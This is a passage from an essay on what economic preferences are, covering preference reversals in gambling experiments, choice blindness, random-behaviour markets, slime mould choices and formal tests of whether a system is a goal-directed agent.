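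Narrowing down the causes of choices also doesn't always show whether someone evaluates her options. Bea's utility function rules out many ways of shopping, such as always buying the cheaper good, but she could still be splitting her money in half without evaluating anything.

### Dispositions with many causes

Guala accepts that preferences explain choices but denies that they have to be mental. In his view a preference is a *belief-dependent disposition*, meaning that an agent with certain beliefs will behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. The disposition's *causal basis* is the process or structure that connects the circumstances to the behaviour. We can often use a disposition to explain something without knowing its basis. For example, people knew that salt is disposed to dissolve in water long before chemists could describe how its ions separate. But such an explanation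 doesn't show how the process works, which is the flaw Molière mocked in doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

A single preference can have several causal bases. Tony was once ill after eating pepperoni pizza, and he has refused it three times since. The first time, he felt sick at the thought of it. The second time, he didn't feel sick, but he remembered being ill and decided against it. By the third time, he refused it out of habit, without thinking. Guala thinks it is correct to say that Tony had the same preference all three times.

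In Tony's case all three bases are psychological. To show that they need not be, Guala compares a person choosing between three cars with a university committee choosing between three candidates for a job.

| Buyer's criterion | Cars, best first | Committee member | Candidates, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | A, B, C | First | Smith, Jones, Brown |
| Speed | C, A, B | Second | Brown, Smith, Jones |
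| Price | B, C, A | Third | Jones, Brown, Smith |

A car buyer finds it hard to weigh comfort against speed and price, so she compares the cars in pairs and picks whichever is better on two of the three criteria. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A three-member committee has to vote on candidates in pairs, and by two votes to one it prefers Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown, and Brown to Smith. The two cycles have the same form, but they need different remedies because the buyer's comes from a mental shortcut and the committee's from its voting rule. The buyer might manage to rank the cars if a salesman presented the information in a way that was easier to weigh up. Presenting the candidates differently wouldn't help the committee, because each member already has a transitive ranking. The committee needs a different voting rule. For instance, if members gave three points to their first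 choice, two to their second and one to their third, the cycle would become a three-way tie.

Guala concludes that economists can use preferences to explain what people, households and committees choose, and leave it to other sciences to explain those preferences. He suggests "sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". Even Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *prospect theory*, according to which people care more about losses than about gains of the same size, fits this division of labour. Kahneman and Tversky used psychology to explain why people have such preferences, but the preferences are still dispositions of the usual kind.

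Functionalists agree with much of this. Dietrich and List also think preferences are real states that we can identify without knowing what they are made of, and they could call the committee's preferences mental. Guala replies that this would be useful only if a single science of the mental could explain the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots, and he doubts that there will be one. He also thinks it misses what economists are arguing about, because functionalists wanted to study the mind without examining its underlying mechanisms, whereas economists who call for more psychology want to examine them. So Guala and the functionalists disagree largely about which states to call "mental". On both views, the guest's preference for tea can help cause her choice, but it doesn't follow that she judges tea to be better.

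### Explaining and advising

Economists and philosophers also use decision theory to say how people ought to choose. Dietrich and List report that Samir Okasha argues we should interpret the theory mentalistically when we want to explain choices, but that the behaviourist interpretation is appropriate when we want to give advice.

An adviser has less to justify on a behaviourist reading of preference than on a mentalist one, even though advice is addressed to someone with a mind. On the behaviourist reading, she asks people only to make their choices consistent with the axioms. Anyone who does so can be described as maximising expected utility, so there is nothing further to recommend. On the mentalist reading, people's degrees of belief and strengths of desire are separate facts about them, and the adviser has to say why they should combine the two by multiplying and adding. Someone might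 prefer to give extra weight to the worst outcome, and the representation theorems don't show that she would be wrong.

The behaviourist adviser still has to say why anyone should be consistent, since a mere disposition isn't irrational, as in Bradley's point about sugar. The adviser could point out that a trader can make money from someone like Anna, but that gives Anna a reason to change only if she cares about losing money.

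### When circumstances change

Which of these views we adopt matters in practice when we have to predict a choice in a situation we haven't seen. Suppose an economist has watched Thoma only on quiet mornings and has recorded coffee every time. Tomorrow Thoma has a meeting. If the options are just "coffee" and "tea", a ranking of her actual choices wrongly predicts coffee. If having a drink before a meeting counts as a different option, the ranking gives no prediction. We could count what she would choose before a meeting as part of her preference, but the economist would still have to find out what that is.

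The flatmate can do better because he knows that Thoma likes the taste of coffee and wants to be calm for meetings, so he expects her to drink tea. He can also predict that she would be glad of decaffeinated coffee, even if nobody has ever offered her any. An economist who shares Thoma's behavioural reading can use the same information, because Thoma does not object to inferring coarse-grained desires from choices. The economist would just not call those desires the preferences in her model.

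Dietrich and List stress that mental explanations are easy to adjust. If we let the cat smell food in the living room, we can predict that it will go there instead of to the kitchen, because its belief has changed but its desire hasn't. They make a similar point about a version of Sen's polite guest, who takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one is gone. Her choices fit both a wish to leave the better fruit for others and a wish to be well thought of. But if she could take an apple without anyone finding out, we would expect her to take the large one only if she had been worried about her reputation.

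If we know an agent's dispositions, in Guala's sense, we can predict how the agent will respond to changes that leave those dispositions intact. For example, Tony normally eats at Pizza Vesuvio, but he would go elsewhere if it charged five dollars more for his favourite pizza. To predict when a disposition will change, we need to know its causal basis. Suppose Tony has avoided pepperoni since falling ill after a meal, and then learns that the salad made him ill. If he avoids pepperoni because he believes it was to blame, he will probably start eating it again. If the thought of it turns his stomach, or he avoids it out of habit, the news may make no difference.

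Bea's case is similar. Suppose a neighbour gives her ten units of the first good, and she has 8 to spend when each good has a price of 1. If she compares bundles and wants the highest product of the two quantities, she will spend everything on the second good, for a product of 10 × 8 = 80. If she follows a rule of splitting her money equally, she will buy four of each, for a product of 14 × 4 = 56. Her earlier purchases fit both explanations, because when she has only what she buys, an equal split also gives the highest product. To predict what she will buy after the gift, the neighbour would have to know whether she compares bundles or follows the rule.

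## Do people's choices match their evaluations?

If the guest ranks tea above coffee, it shouldn't matter how we ask her. She should take tea when the host offers both, and put a higher price on a cup of tea than on a cup of coffee. Psychologists have tested this with gambles and found that many people rank two gambles one way when they choose between them and the opposite way when they price them.

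Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered a student two bets. The safe bet gave him a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost him 100. The long shot gave him an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost him 150. He chose the safe bet all three times. When they asked for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, he wanted 400 points for the safe bet every time, but 500, then 650, then 550 for the long shot. In an interview afterwards, he said he was satisfied with both his choices and his prices.

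Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other is a *preference reversal*. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three experiments, using pairs of bets with about the same average payoff:

| Participants | Task after choosing | Safe-bet choices where the long shot got the higher price | Long-shot choices where the safe bet got the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets | Name a selling price | 83% | 6% |
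| 74 students, imaginary bets | Name a buying price | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real money | Name a selling price | 56% | 11% |

The 14 students had good reason to name honest prices. For each bet, the experimenters drew an offer with a roulette wheel. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, he sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise he played it. Overstating what the bet was worth to him could only lose him a sale he wanted, and understating it could only make him sell when he didn't want to.

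Indifference doesn't explain the reversals. In the largest experiment, participants rated the strength of each preference from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). The average was 2.94, and it was just as high for choices they later reversed.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether random mistakes could explain the pattern. Their model assumed that participants truly rank the safe bet higher with probability *p*, and misreport their ranking at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. For the largest experiment, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to be 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25, so no value of *p* fits.

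Their own explanation is that people process the same information differently in the two tasks. Someone naming a price starts from the amount he could win and lowers it to allow for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough. This hardly matters for a bet he will almost certainly win, but it matters a lot for a long shot. In the largest experiment, selling prices averaged 7 cents below the average payoff for safe bets and $3.56 above it for long shots.

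When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point. In the experiment with buying prices, a bigger prize on the long shot led more participants to price it higher but did not change how many chose it. The possible losses affected choices but not prices. Participants chose the safe bet 73 per cent of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss, and 34 per cent when it carried the smaller one.

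Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among experienced gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but the reversals persisted even with real money at stake.

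### A faulty price or no ranking at all

The student's answers seem circular. He chose the safe bet over the long shot, but he values the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400. His preferences might be circular, or one of his prices might not be the amount he would treat as equal to the bet. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) found that circular choices are not the main cause of reversals, and that choosing and valuing seem to involve different mental processes.

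An economist who wants only a choice ordering could therefore keep one by counting direct choices between bets and ignoring prices. But selling a bet for 550 points is also a choice, between the bet and the points. If she counts both kinds of choice, and assumes that the student would rather have more points, no ranking fits all the student's choices.

Reversals cause a different problem for the view that preferences are comparative evaluations. The student evaluated the two bets carefully and repeatedly, and reached opposite conclusions depending on the task. Many psychologists infer that people have no stable preferences for such tasks to measure, and instead *construct* a preference when they need one. One of the 14 students described something like this, saying that his view of what the long shot was worth changed when he saw it alone, because he wasn't comparing it with anything.

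A constructed preference can still be a comparative evaluation. Someone who works out on the spot that he would rather have the safe bet does rank it higher, and may choose it for that reason. But he didn't have that ranking before the question, and a different question might have led him to a different one. The evidence for constructed preferences therefore counts against the stability and context independence that economists assume, which Hausman already treats as idealisations, but it doesn't show that people choose without evaluating.

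It may not even show that their rankings are unstable. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, point out that all measurements of preference are noisy, and that the noise can differ between tasks and between people. The 1971 calculation allowed error rates to differ between the two tasks but not between people.

Suppose half of a group ranks the safe bet above the long shot and the other half ranks the long shot first. Everyone's choices match their ranking 90 per cent of the time. The prices people put on the bets match their ranking 90 per cent of the time if they favour the long shot, but only 55 per cent if they favour the safe bet. Half the group will then choose the safe bet, but only 32.5 per cent will put the higher price on it (half of 55 per cent plus half of 10 per cent). This looks like a systematic reversal, although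 nobody's ranking has changed.

O'Donoghue and colleagues first assume only that each person's answers are more likely than not to match her ranking in both tasks. They then add stronger assumptions and compare the predictions with 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent papers. In 70 to 80 per cent of these, more people chose the safer option than priced it higher. Yet even under the strongest assumptions, 80 to 90 per cent of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences.

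Noise alone still does not easily explain the results of Lichtenstein and Slovic's largest experiment. Participants gave the safe bet the higher price in only 11.6 per cent of comparisons. If those who favoured the safe bet priced it higher at least half the time, it was the favourite in at most 23.2 per cent of comparisons. Yet participants chose it 51 per cent of the time. Even if they always chose it when they favoured it, they must also have chosen it more than a third of the time when they did not. That error rate is high for people who mostly described their preferences as more than slight.

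Finding that data are compatible with stable preferences is also weak evidence of stability when the test would rarely detect instability. In the data from the two recent papers, O'Donoghue and colleagues could link each person's choices to the prices that person gave. They divided these data into 84 groups, made specific assumptions about how preferences and errors are distributed, and rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of the groups. Faulty assumptions, rather than unstable preferences, could explain these rejections. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups and more cautious when pricing in the other half, so if preferences do shift between tasks, it isn't simply because choosing makes people cautious.

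Methods of measuring preference also disagree in ways other than reversals. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found systematic violations of *procedure invariance*, the principle that different ways of measuring a preference should produce the same result.

A person could also have a stable ranking and a bad method of pricing. In that case, the student preferred the safe bet all along, and his prices were poor evidence of it. Some economists who compare the two tasks treat choices as the better measure. But they need a reason to trust choices more, and the disagreement between choices and prices doesn't provide one.

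### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues cast doubt on whether we can settle such cases by asking people why they chose as they did. They showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 rounds, they used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen.

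In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and 70 per cent were still undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice by mentioning features that only the face they had rejected had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons people gave for swapped and for real choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity or emotion.

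Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and they have replicated it in several settings. *Magic on the Menu* describes a supermarket version in which shoppers tasted two jams or teas and chose their favourite. The experimenters then turned the jars, which had a compartment at each end, upside down, so shoppers got the other jam or tea when they tasted again and explained their choice. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications with moral decisions and with people's reports of their own symptoms.

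The Singaporean participants in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* noticed only 16.9 per cent of swaps at the time. Their preferences also shifted towards the faces they believed they had chosen, though the shift lasted only minutes. In these cases the evaluation followed the belief about the choice, whereas when we explain a choice by a preference, we assume the evaluation came first.

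When participants didn't mention a swap, the experimenters inferred that they hadn't noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this inference on 64 people. Participants chose between pictures on a computer, which later showed them a picture they hadn't chosen in eight of 30 rounds. The researchers measured participants' pupils throughout, because pupils widen when people are surprised. Afterwards they told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs.

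With colour photographs, the 41 participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. They later identified 83 per cent of the swaps they hadn't reported, and on average each wrongly picked out fewer than one unswapped pair. Ten had never mentioned a swap. Nine of these said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had gone along with it and given reasons for the picture in front of them. In both experiments, participants' pupils widened more at swapped pictures, whether or not they reported the swap.

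Grassi and colleagues conclude that many people who appear blind to their choices notice the swap and keep quiet. Their evidence is much weaker for faces, which Johansson and Hall had used. The 23 participants who saw faces later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they hadn't reported, and some of those may have been lucky guesses. Wider pupils could reflect mental effort as well as conscious surprise. People may also suspect a computer more readily than a photograph someone has just handed them. So covert noticing probably explains part of choice blindness, but it is unclear how much of the original result it explains.

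Choice blindness is a problem for mentalists who rely on people's explanations. Even if every participant noticed the swaps, some still made up reasons for choices they hadn't made. Choice blindness doesn't affect a choice ordering, because the experimenter's record of what people picked remains correct.

Noticing a swap is also weaker evidence of evaluation than it seems. Someone who picked a face by tossing a coin could notice the swap, and someone who compared the faces carefully could forget which she had chosen. The confidence ratings that Grassi and colleagues collected are better evidence. The more confident participants were about a choice, the more likely they were to report that the computer had swapped it. A record of choices doesn't distinguish a confident choice from a near toss-up, but these participants could, and the difference affected whether they reported a swap.

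### Choosing against a preference

In all these experiments, people seem to choose what they prefer at the moment of choosing. In other cases, people seem to choose in spite of their preferences. In *Private and Public Preferences* (1990), the economist Timur Kuran considers someone who joins a riot against the government. Joining shows that he would rather riot than not, but it doesn't show that he wants a change of government, since he may have joined only because he thought staying out was dangerous.

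The rioter ranks joining the crowd above standing aside, so by joining he acts on his preference between the two options he has. But he hides his ranking of two outcomes he can't choose between, the government falling and the government surviving. Observers who measure opposition by the size of the crowd will be misled, like someone who infers a voter's favourite candidate from a tactical vote. They will also be surprised if the crowd disperses as soon as it is safe to stay at home.

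Commitment is a harder case because it concerns the options the person actually has. Sen would say that the guest who boycotts the only coffee in the house acts against her preference, whereas Hausman counts the boycott as part of her preference.

Decancq describes a similar decision that economists face about psychologists' findings. When the wording of a question or a fear of losses changes what people choose, economists can treat the wording or the fear as something that affects preferences, or as a separate influence on choice. Hausman treats it as affecting preferences, and Decancq finds him convincing.

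Hausman's claim that people never knowingly choose what they prefer less follows from how he defines preference, not from evidence about people, so no experiment could confirm it. Whatever we discover about the guest's motives, he can include it in her ranking. If the host's disapproving look changed her mind, for example, then it changed her preference. Hausman accepts that evidence cannot refute his claim, and he describes it as a choice economists make about how to build their models.

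Evidence can still show whether the definition is useful. If a preference includes every influence on choice, the student choosing between bets had one preference when he picked and another when he set prices, and we could not have predicted either from the other. The definition works better for the guest, because her boycott will probably influence her choice of coffee tomorrow too.

Hausman's definition doesn't distinguish weakness of will from a change of mind, whereas Bradley's can, because it requires a judgement. Suppose the guest asks her host at eight in the evening to lock the coffee away because she wants to sleep, but at midnight she finds the key and makes herself a cup. Her two choices conflict, but they don't show whether she changed her mind or gave in to a craving while still thinking it a bad idea.

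To tell which happened, we could ask her while the kettle is boiling whether she thinks she should be doing this. Choice blindness is only a limited reason to be careful with her answer, because participants in those experiments explained an earlier choice, whereas she would be judging what she is doing now. If she says it is a mistake and drinks the coffee anyway, we have some evidence that her choice doesn't match her judgement.

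### Choices and what is good for people

The difference matters to economists who advise governments, because they often assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer. If preferring something is just choosing it, that assumption makes people's choices the standard of what is good for them, so no one can choose badly for herself.

It is hard to accept that people's choices match their evaluations when they have false beliefs. Decancq quotes Hausman's example of Romeo, who takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. She is alive, so his actual options are to die or to elope with her. He chooses death, but nobody would conclude that death was better for him.

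Choices can also be inconsistent. The student's choices imply that he is better off with the safe bet, but his prices imply the opposite. An economist who wants to keep choice as the standard could apply it only where all of a person's choices agree, and so draw no conclusion about which bet is better for him. This is reasonably cautious, but it lets a careless answer block a conclusion as easily as a careful one. It also doesn't help with Romeo, because he makes only one choice and there is no other for it to conflict with.

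Hausman thinks that preferences are evidence of what is good for people but don't determine it. As Decancq explains, he argues that people who are well informed and concerned with their own interests prefer things because those things are good for them. Economists can therefore keep using methods that rely on information about people's preferences, such as cost-benefit analysis, without claiming that getting what one prefers is what makes a life go well.

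Both of Hausman's conditions matter. Romeo is not well informed. The guest who leaves the last cup of coffee for another visitor is, but she isn't thinking only of herself, so her choice is poor evidence that tea is better for her. Hausman also uses an example of Derek Parfit's, in which someone wants a sick stranger to recover. If the stranger recovers, the person's preference is satisfied, but her own life has not obviously gone any better. Correcting her beliefs or letting her reflect for longer wouldn't change this.

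Decancq objects that Hausman never defines what it is for something to be good for a person. Hausman thinks economists don't need a definition, because preferences can be evidence of welfare whichever theory of welfare is correct. This is plausible as long as the theories agree about when preferences are misleading. They would all count Romeo's belief as a reason to discount his choice, but they would disagree about someone who prefers a demanding life to a pleasant one. Her preference is bad evidence if welfare is pleasure, but may be good evidence if welfare includes achievement.

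We can partly judge which of the two bets is good for the student without choosing a theory. The long shot pays 385 points on average, but he priced it at 550, so he would refuse a certain 500 for it. If he only wants points, refusing would lose him 115 on average. He might enjoy taking risks, but then it is odd that he chose the safe bet three times. So his choices are probably better evidence of which bet is good for him than his prices are.

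Another approach is to point out the conflict to people and let them reconsider. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this with 11 of the 14 students who had played for money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed one only after hearing how a trader could exploit them. A trader using a student's own prices could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 400, gaining 150 points each time. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings. The interviewer pressed harder the longer a student held out, so some of the nine who changed an answer may have done so to end the argument.

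## Does consistent choice show that a system has preferences?

The students whose prices conflicted with their choices still evaluated the bets, so people can have preferences without being consistent. It is less clear whether a system that chooses consistently must have preferences. Two results in economics give reason to doubt it, because they show that buyers and traders who don't rank anything can produce orderly behaviour.

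### Random buyers and traders

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker considered buyers who choose at random from what they can afford. Suppose each buyer in a large crowd has 8 to spend on two goods and picks a point on her budget line at random. On average they spend 4 on each good, so the average purchase is (4,2) at prices (1,2) and (2,4) at prices (2,1). When the price of the first good doubles, average purchases of it halve. The crowd buys less of a good when its price rises, as the theory of demand predicts, although no buyer has compared any bundles. The budget is enough to produce this result, because a higher price makes bundles with a lot of that good unaffordable.

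These averages match what Bea buys when she splits her money in half. Since a utility function fits her purchases at any prices, the same function fits the crowd's averages, but it doesn't fit the individuals' purchases. The random participants that Choi and colleagues simulated all violated the generalised axiom. An economist who saw only the totals would find them perfectly consistent, even though they don't come from a single consumer.

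In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the human traders in a market experiment with programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that no program could pay more for a unit than it was worth to that program, or sell one for less than it cost. If a unit is worth £10 to a buyer and costs the seller £4, a sale creates a gain of £6, whatever the price. With this restriction, the market as a whole achieved close to 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade, even though each program's bids or offers were still random within its limits.

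Consistent choices by a group are therefore poor evidence about its members. Consistent members are also poor evidence of a consistent group, since each member of Guala's committee had a transitive ranking but the committee did not. Consistent choices by a single organism are harder to explain without attributing preferences to it.

### Slime mould

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with many nuclei and no brain. It feeds by spreading a network of veins over its food. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested whether its choices are consistent. They offered fed and starved moulds oatmeal in three strengths, placed either in the dark or in the light, which damages the mould. The moulds therefore sometimes had to choose between richer food and a safer place to eat.

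The experimenters tested whether the slime mould's choices met two conditions. They met the first, transitivity, since the choices between pairs of foods fitted a single order. They broke the second, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that adding a third option doesn't change the choice between the first two. According to National Geographic's *brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, moulds that had split about evenly between two foods split about 80 to 20 once the experimenters added a third, poorer food. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* instead reports that starved moulds already favoured one food and favoured it much more after the addition.

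Differences between individual moulds can't explain this. If each mould had its own fixed ranking, a new food could only take choices away from the old ones, so it could not raise the share of one of them from half to about 80 per cent. A tie on the small menu that disappears on the larger one violates Sen's condition beta.

Biologists can partly explain this behaviour by how the mould grows. When a vein reaches food, fluid flows through it faster and it thickens at the expense of other veins (Beekman and Latty 2015, *Brainless but Multi-Headed*). A small early lead can therefore grow into a large one. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* suggests that this may be why the mould's choices depend so strongly on how many options it has. The explanation doesn't mention evaluation, but neither would a neural explanation of human choice, so this alone doesn't show that the mould has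 no preferences. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) even conclude, in *Decision-making without a brain*, that the mould compares the relative qualities of options and combines information from repeated samples.

Consistency also doesn't increase with the complexity of the organism. The worm *C. elegans* has a nervous system, but *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that it chose one smell over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. The researchers checked that this circle did not come from combining the choices of worms that ranked the smells differently, as can happen when a committee votes.

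A system can also break the conditions while optimising. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can violate both transitivity and independence. The food on offer now may indicate what will be available soon, so adding an option can change which of the others is worth taking. Sen's visitor similarly learned something about her host from the offer of cocaine. If the description of each option includes what the menu indicates about future food, the animal's choices become consistent again.

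### Any behaviour maximises something

If redescription can make choices consistent, we may be able to find a utility function for any behaviour. There are two simple ways to do this.

One uses a utility function over whole histories of the world. Let *h*\* be the history that actually happened, and define

*U*(*h*) = 1 if *h* is *h*\*, and *U*(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

The system's behaviour led to a history with a utility of 1, the maximum, so it behaved optimally, whatever it did. This holds even if the world is unpredictable, provided the system itself doesn't act at random. At every step it took the action that belongs to *h*\*, so no other behaviour would have made *h*\* more likely.

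The other way uses rewards. For any policy π that picks one action in each situation, define

*r*(*s*,*a*) = +1 if *a* is the action that π takes in situation *s*, and −1 otherwise.

Over *n* steps, a system that follows π earns *n*, the most any system could earn. A system that departs from π even once earns at most *n* − 2. So π is the best policy for this reward function, and the only best one in the situations that come up. If someone tosses a coin to choose between tea and coffee, the function has to be slightly different, giving +1 for either drink. Tossing the coin is then optimal, but so is always taking tea.

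A falling stone maximises utility by the same argument. We can treat its position and speed as its situation and its next movement as its action, and assign +1 to the movement that gravity produces and −1 to any other. The agent whose choices of drinks form a cycle also maximises utility if we treat the menu as her situation.

The history function doesn't cover what the system would have done in other circumstances. The reward function does, but only because we had to know the system's policy for all of them before we could write the function down. Neither lets us predict anything we didn't already know. We therefore learn nothing about a system from the fact that it maximises *some* utility function, and anyone who wants to use utility functions as evidence of preferences has to say which ones count.

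### Restricting the utility function

The representation theorems don't prevent this result, because they allow any outcomes, including whole histories. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows that applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to sequences of choices gives each sequence its own utility, unrelated to the others. Suppose a guest chooses tea or coffee, and then cake or a biscuit. The axioms alone allow her to rank cake above a biscuit after tea and below it after coffee.

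Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh add further axioms that limit what utility can depend on. *Memorylessness* requires the ranking of what comes next to be independent of what came before, which rules out the guest's ranking. Each step then needs only two numbers, a reward and a multiplier on everything that follows. A stronger axiom removes the multipliers, so utility is the sum of the rewards. The strongest makes utility depend only on where a sequence starts and ends.

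Most of these restrictions don't block the trivial reward function. Its rewards of +1 or −1 at each step are summed in the ordinary way, and they don't depend on history if the policy doesn't. Only the last axiom excludes this function, because it doesn't allow rewards for actions as such.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take a similar approach. They let the utility function depend only on chosen variables, such as whether a mouse gets some cheese, that exclude the system's own actions. This works badly when an outcome is just a record of the actions. They point out that measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful, because a flexible enough utility function could reward exactly that text.

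Another approach is to allow any utility function but treat complicated ones as unlikely. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how probable it is that a physical structure has a utility function *u*:

*P*(*u* | structure) = *P*(structure | *u*) × *P*(*u*) / *P*(structure).

Here *P*(structure | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximise *u* would have chosen this structure. It is low if many other structures would have served equally well. Almost everything increases entropy, for example, so increasing entropy is hardly a sign of having that as a goal. *P*(*u*) is the plausibility of the utility function, which Oesterheld suggests halving, in effect, for every extra binary digit needed to write the function down.

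Suppose we have seen someone choose between tea and coffee 20 times, and she took tea every time. A function that rewards tea might take 5 binary digits to write down, and one that lists all 20 choices separately might take 25. Both fit her choices perfectly, but the shorter one starts out 2²⁰, or about a million, times more probable. The longer one is still possible, but we have no reason to take it seriously.

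The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and Oesterheld accepts that these probabilities are ultimately subjective. He also denies that there is a true utility function for them to describe, since only the structure exists in a purely physical world. Simplicity doesn't exclude the stone either, because "be as low as possible" is a short description of a goal, and a falling stone's motion fits that goal well.

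### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, argue that saying a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. So we should compare the description in terms of goals with the best description that does without them. They take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that it makes sense to treat something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict what it does.

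They call a system a *device* if we describe it by how it responds to each input, and an *agent* if we describe it by what it optimises. Starting from even odds, they calculate which description makes the observed behaviour more probable. In their test, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts to its last move and whatever is in front of it. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some chance of a wrong move at each step.

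The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability of the triangle's path under each description, so a lower number means a better prediction. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
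| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The odds are over 900 to 1 that the triangle that goes straight to the magenta balloon is an agent rather than a device. The triangle that wanders to the blue balloon also counts as an agent, because few devices would get there. The odds are about 12 to 1 that the random triangle is a device, although neither description predicts its movement well.

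The answer depends on which kinds of agents we consider. In another run, the triangle went towards the magenta balloon and then turned back to the green one. Describing it as a device scored 64.5 and describing it as an agent with a single goal scored 92.1. Lower scores are better, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the agent description of the same behaviour scored 30.3, so the triangle looked like an agent.

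A good score also doesn't show how the system works. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go, could play at a high level by reacting to the position without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that the network's internal workings are a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but that "it wants to win" is a very short description. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "start heating when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

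### If the effects of actions changed

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it isn't there for that reason, and it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

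In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, it gets the cheese with probability 0.3.

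A mouse that goes right may want cheese, or it may just have a habit of going right. To find out, we can move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or leave it on the right and put the mouse on ice so slippery that it usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it tries to reach. After enough trials to learn about the change, a mouse that goes right to get the cheese will start trying to go left in both cases, but a mouse with only a habit won't. A falling stone also fails this test, since changing the consequences of its fall doesn't change how it falls.

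A thermostat fails this test too. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass when taken together. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process counts as an agent but the policy it produces generally doesn't, because the policy can't adapt to such a change once training stops.

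The test requires us to distinguish a change in a system's policy from a new response under the old policy. When experimenters blocked some routes in a maze and opened others, the slime mould built a new network. We could call this a new policy, or say that the mould followed the same rule of growth in new surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues note that Kenton and colleagues' method requires a person to make this distinction by hand and gives only yes-or-no answers.

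### Scoring a mouse

Their own measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, instead gives a system a number based on how much better we can predict its behaviour if we assume that it is pursuing a particular goal.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can smell which side it is on. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

1. Propose a utility function. Here it is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
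2. Work out what a mouse with this goal would do at each level of competence, assuming nothing else about it. This means taking the most random behaviour that achieves a given average utility. The mouse then goes towards the cheese with probability *e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^−β), where β measures competence. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it almost always gets the cheese.
3. Choose the β that best predicts the actual mouse. The formula gives 0.8 when β is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.
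4. Compare this prediction with a pure guess. The average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse does is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a guess of 50 per cent it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference is the score, 0.19.

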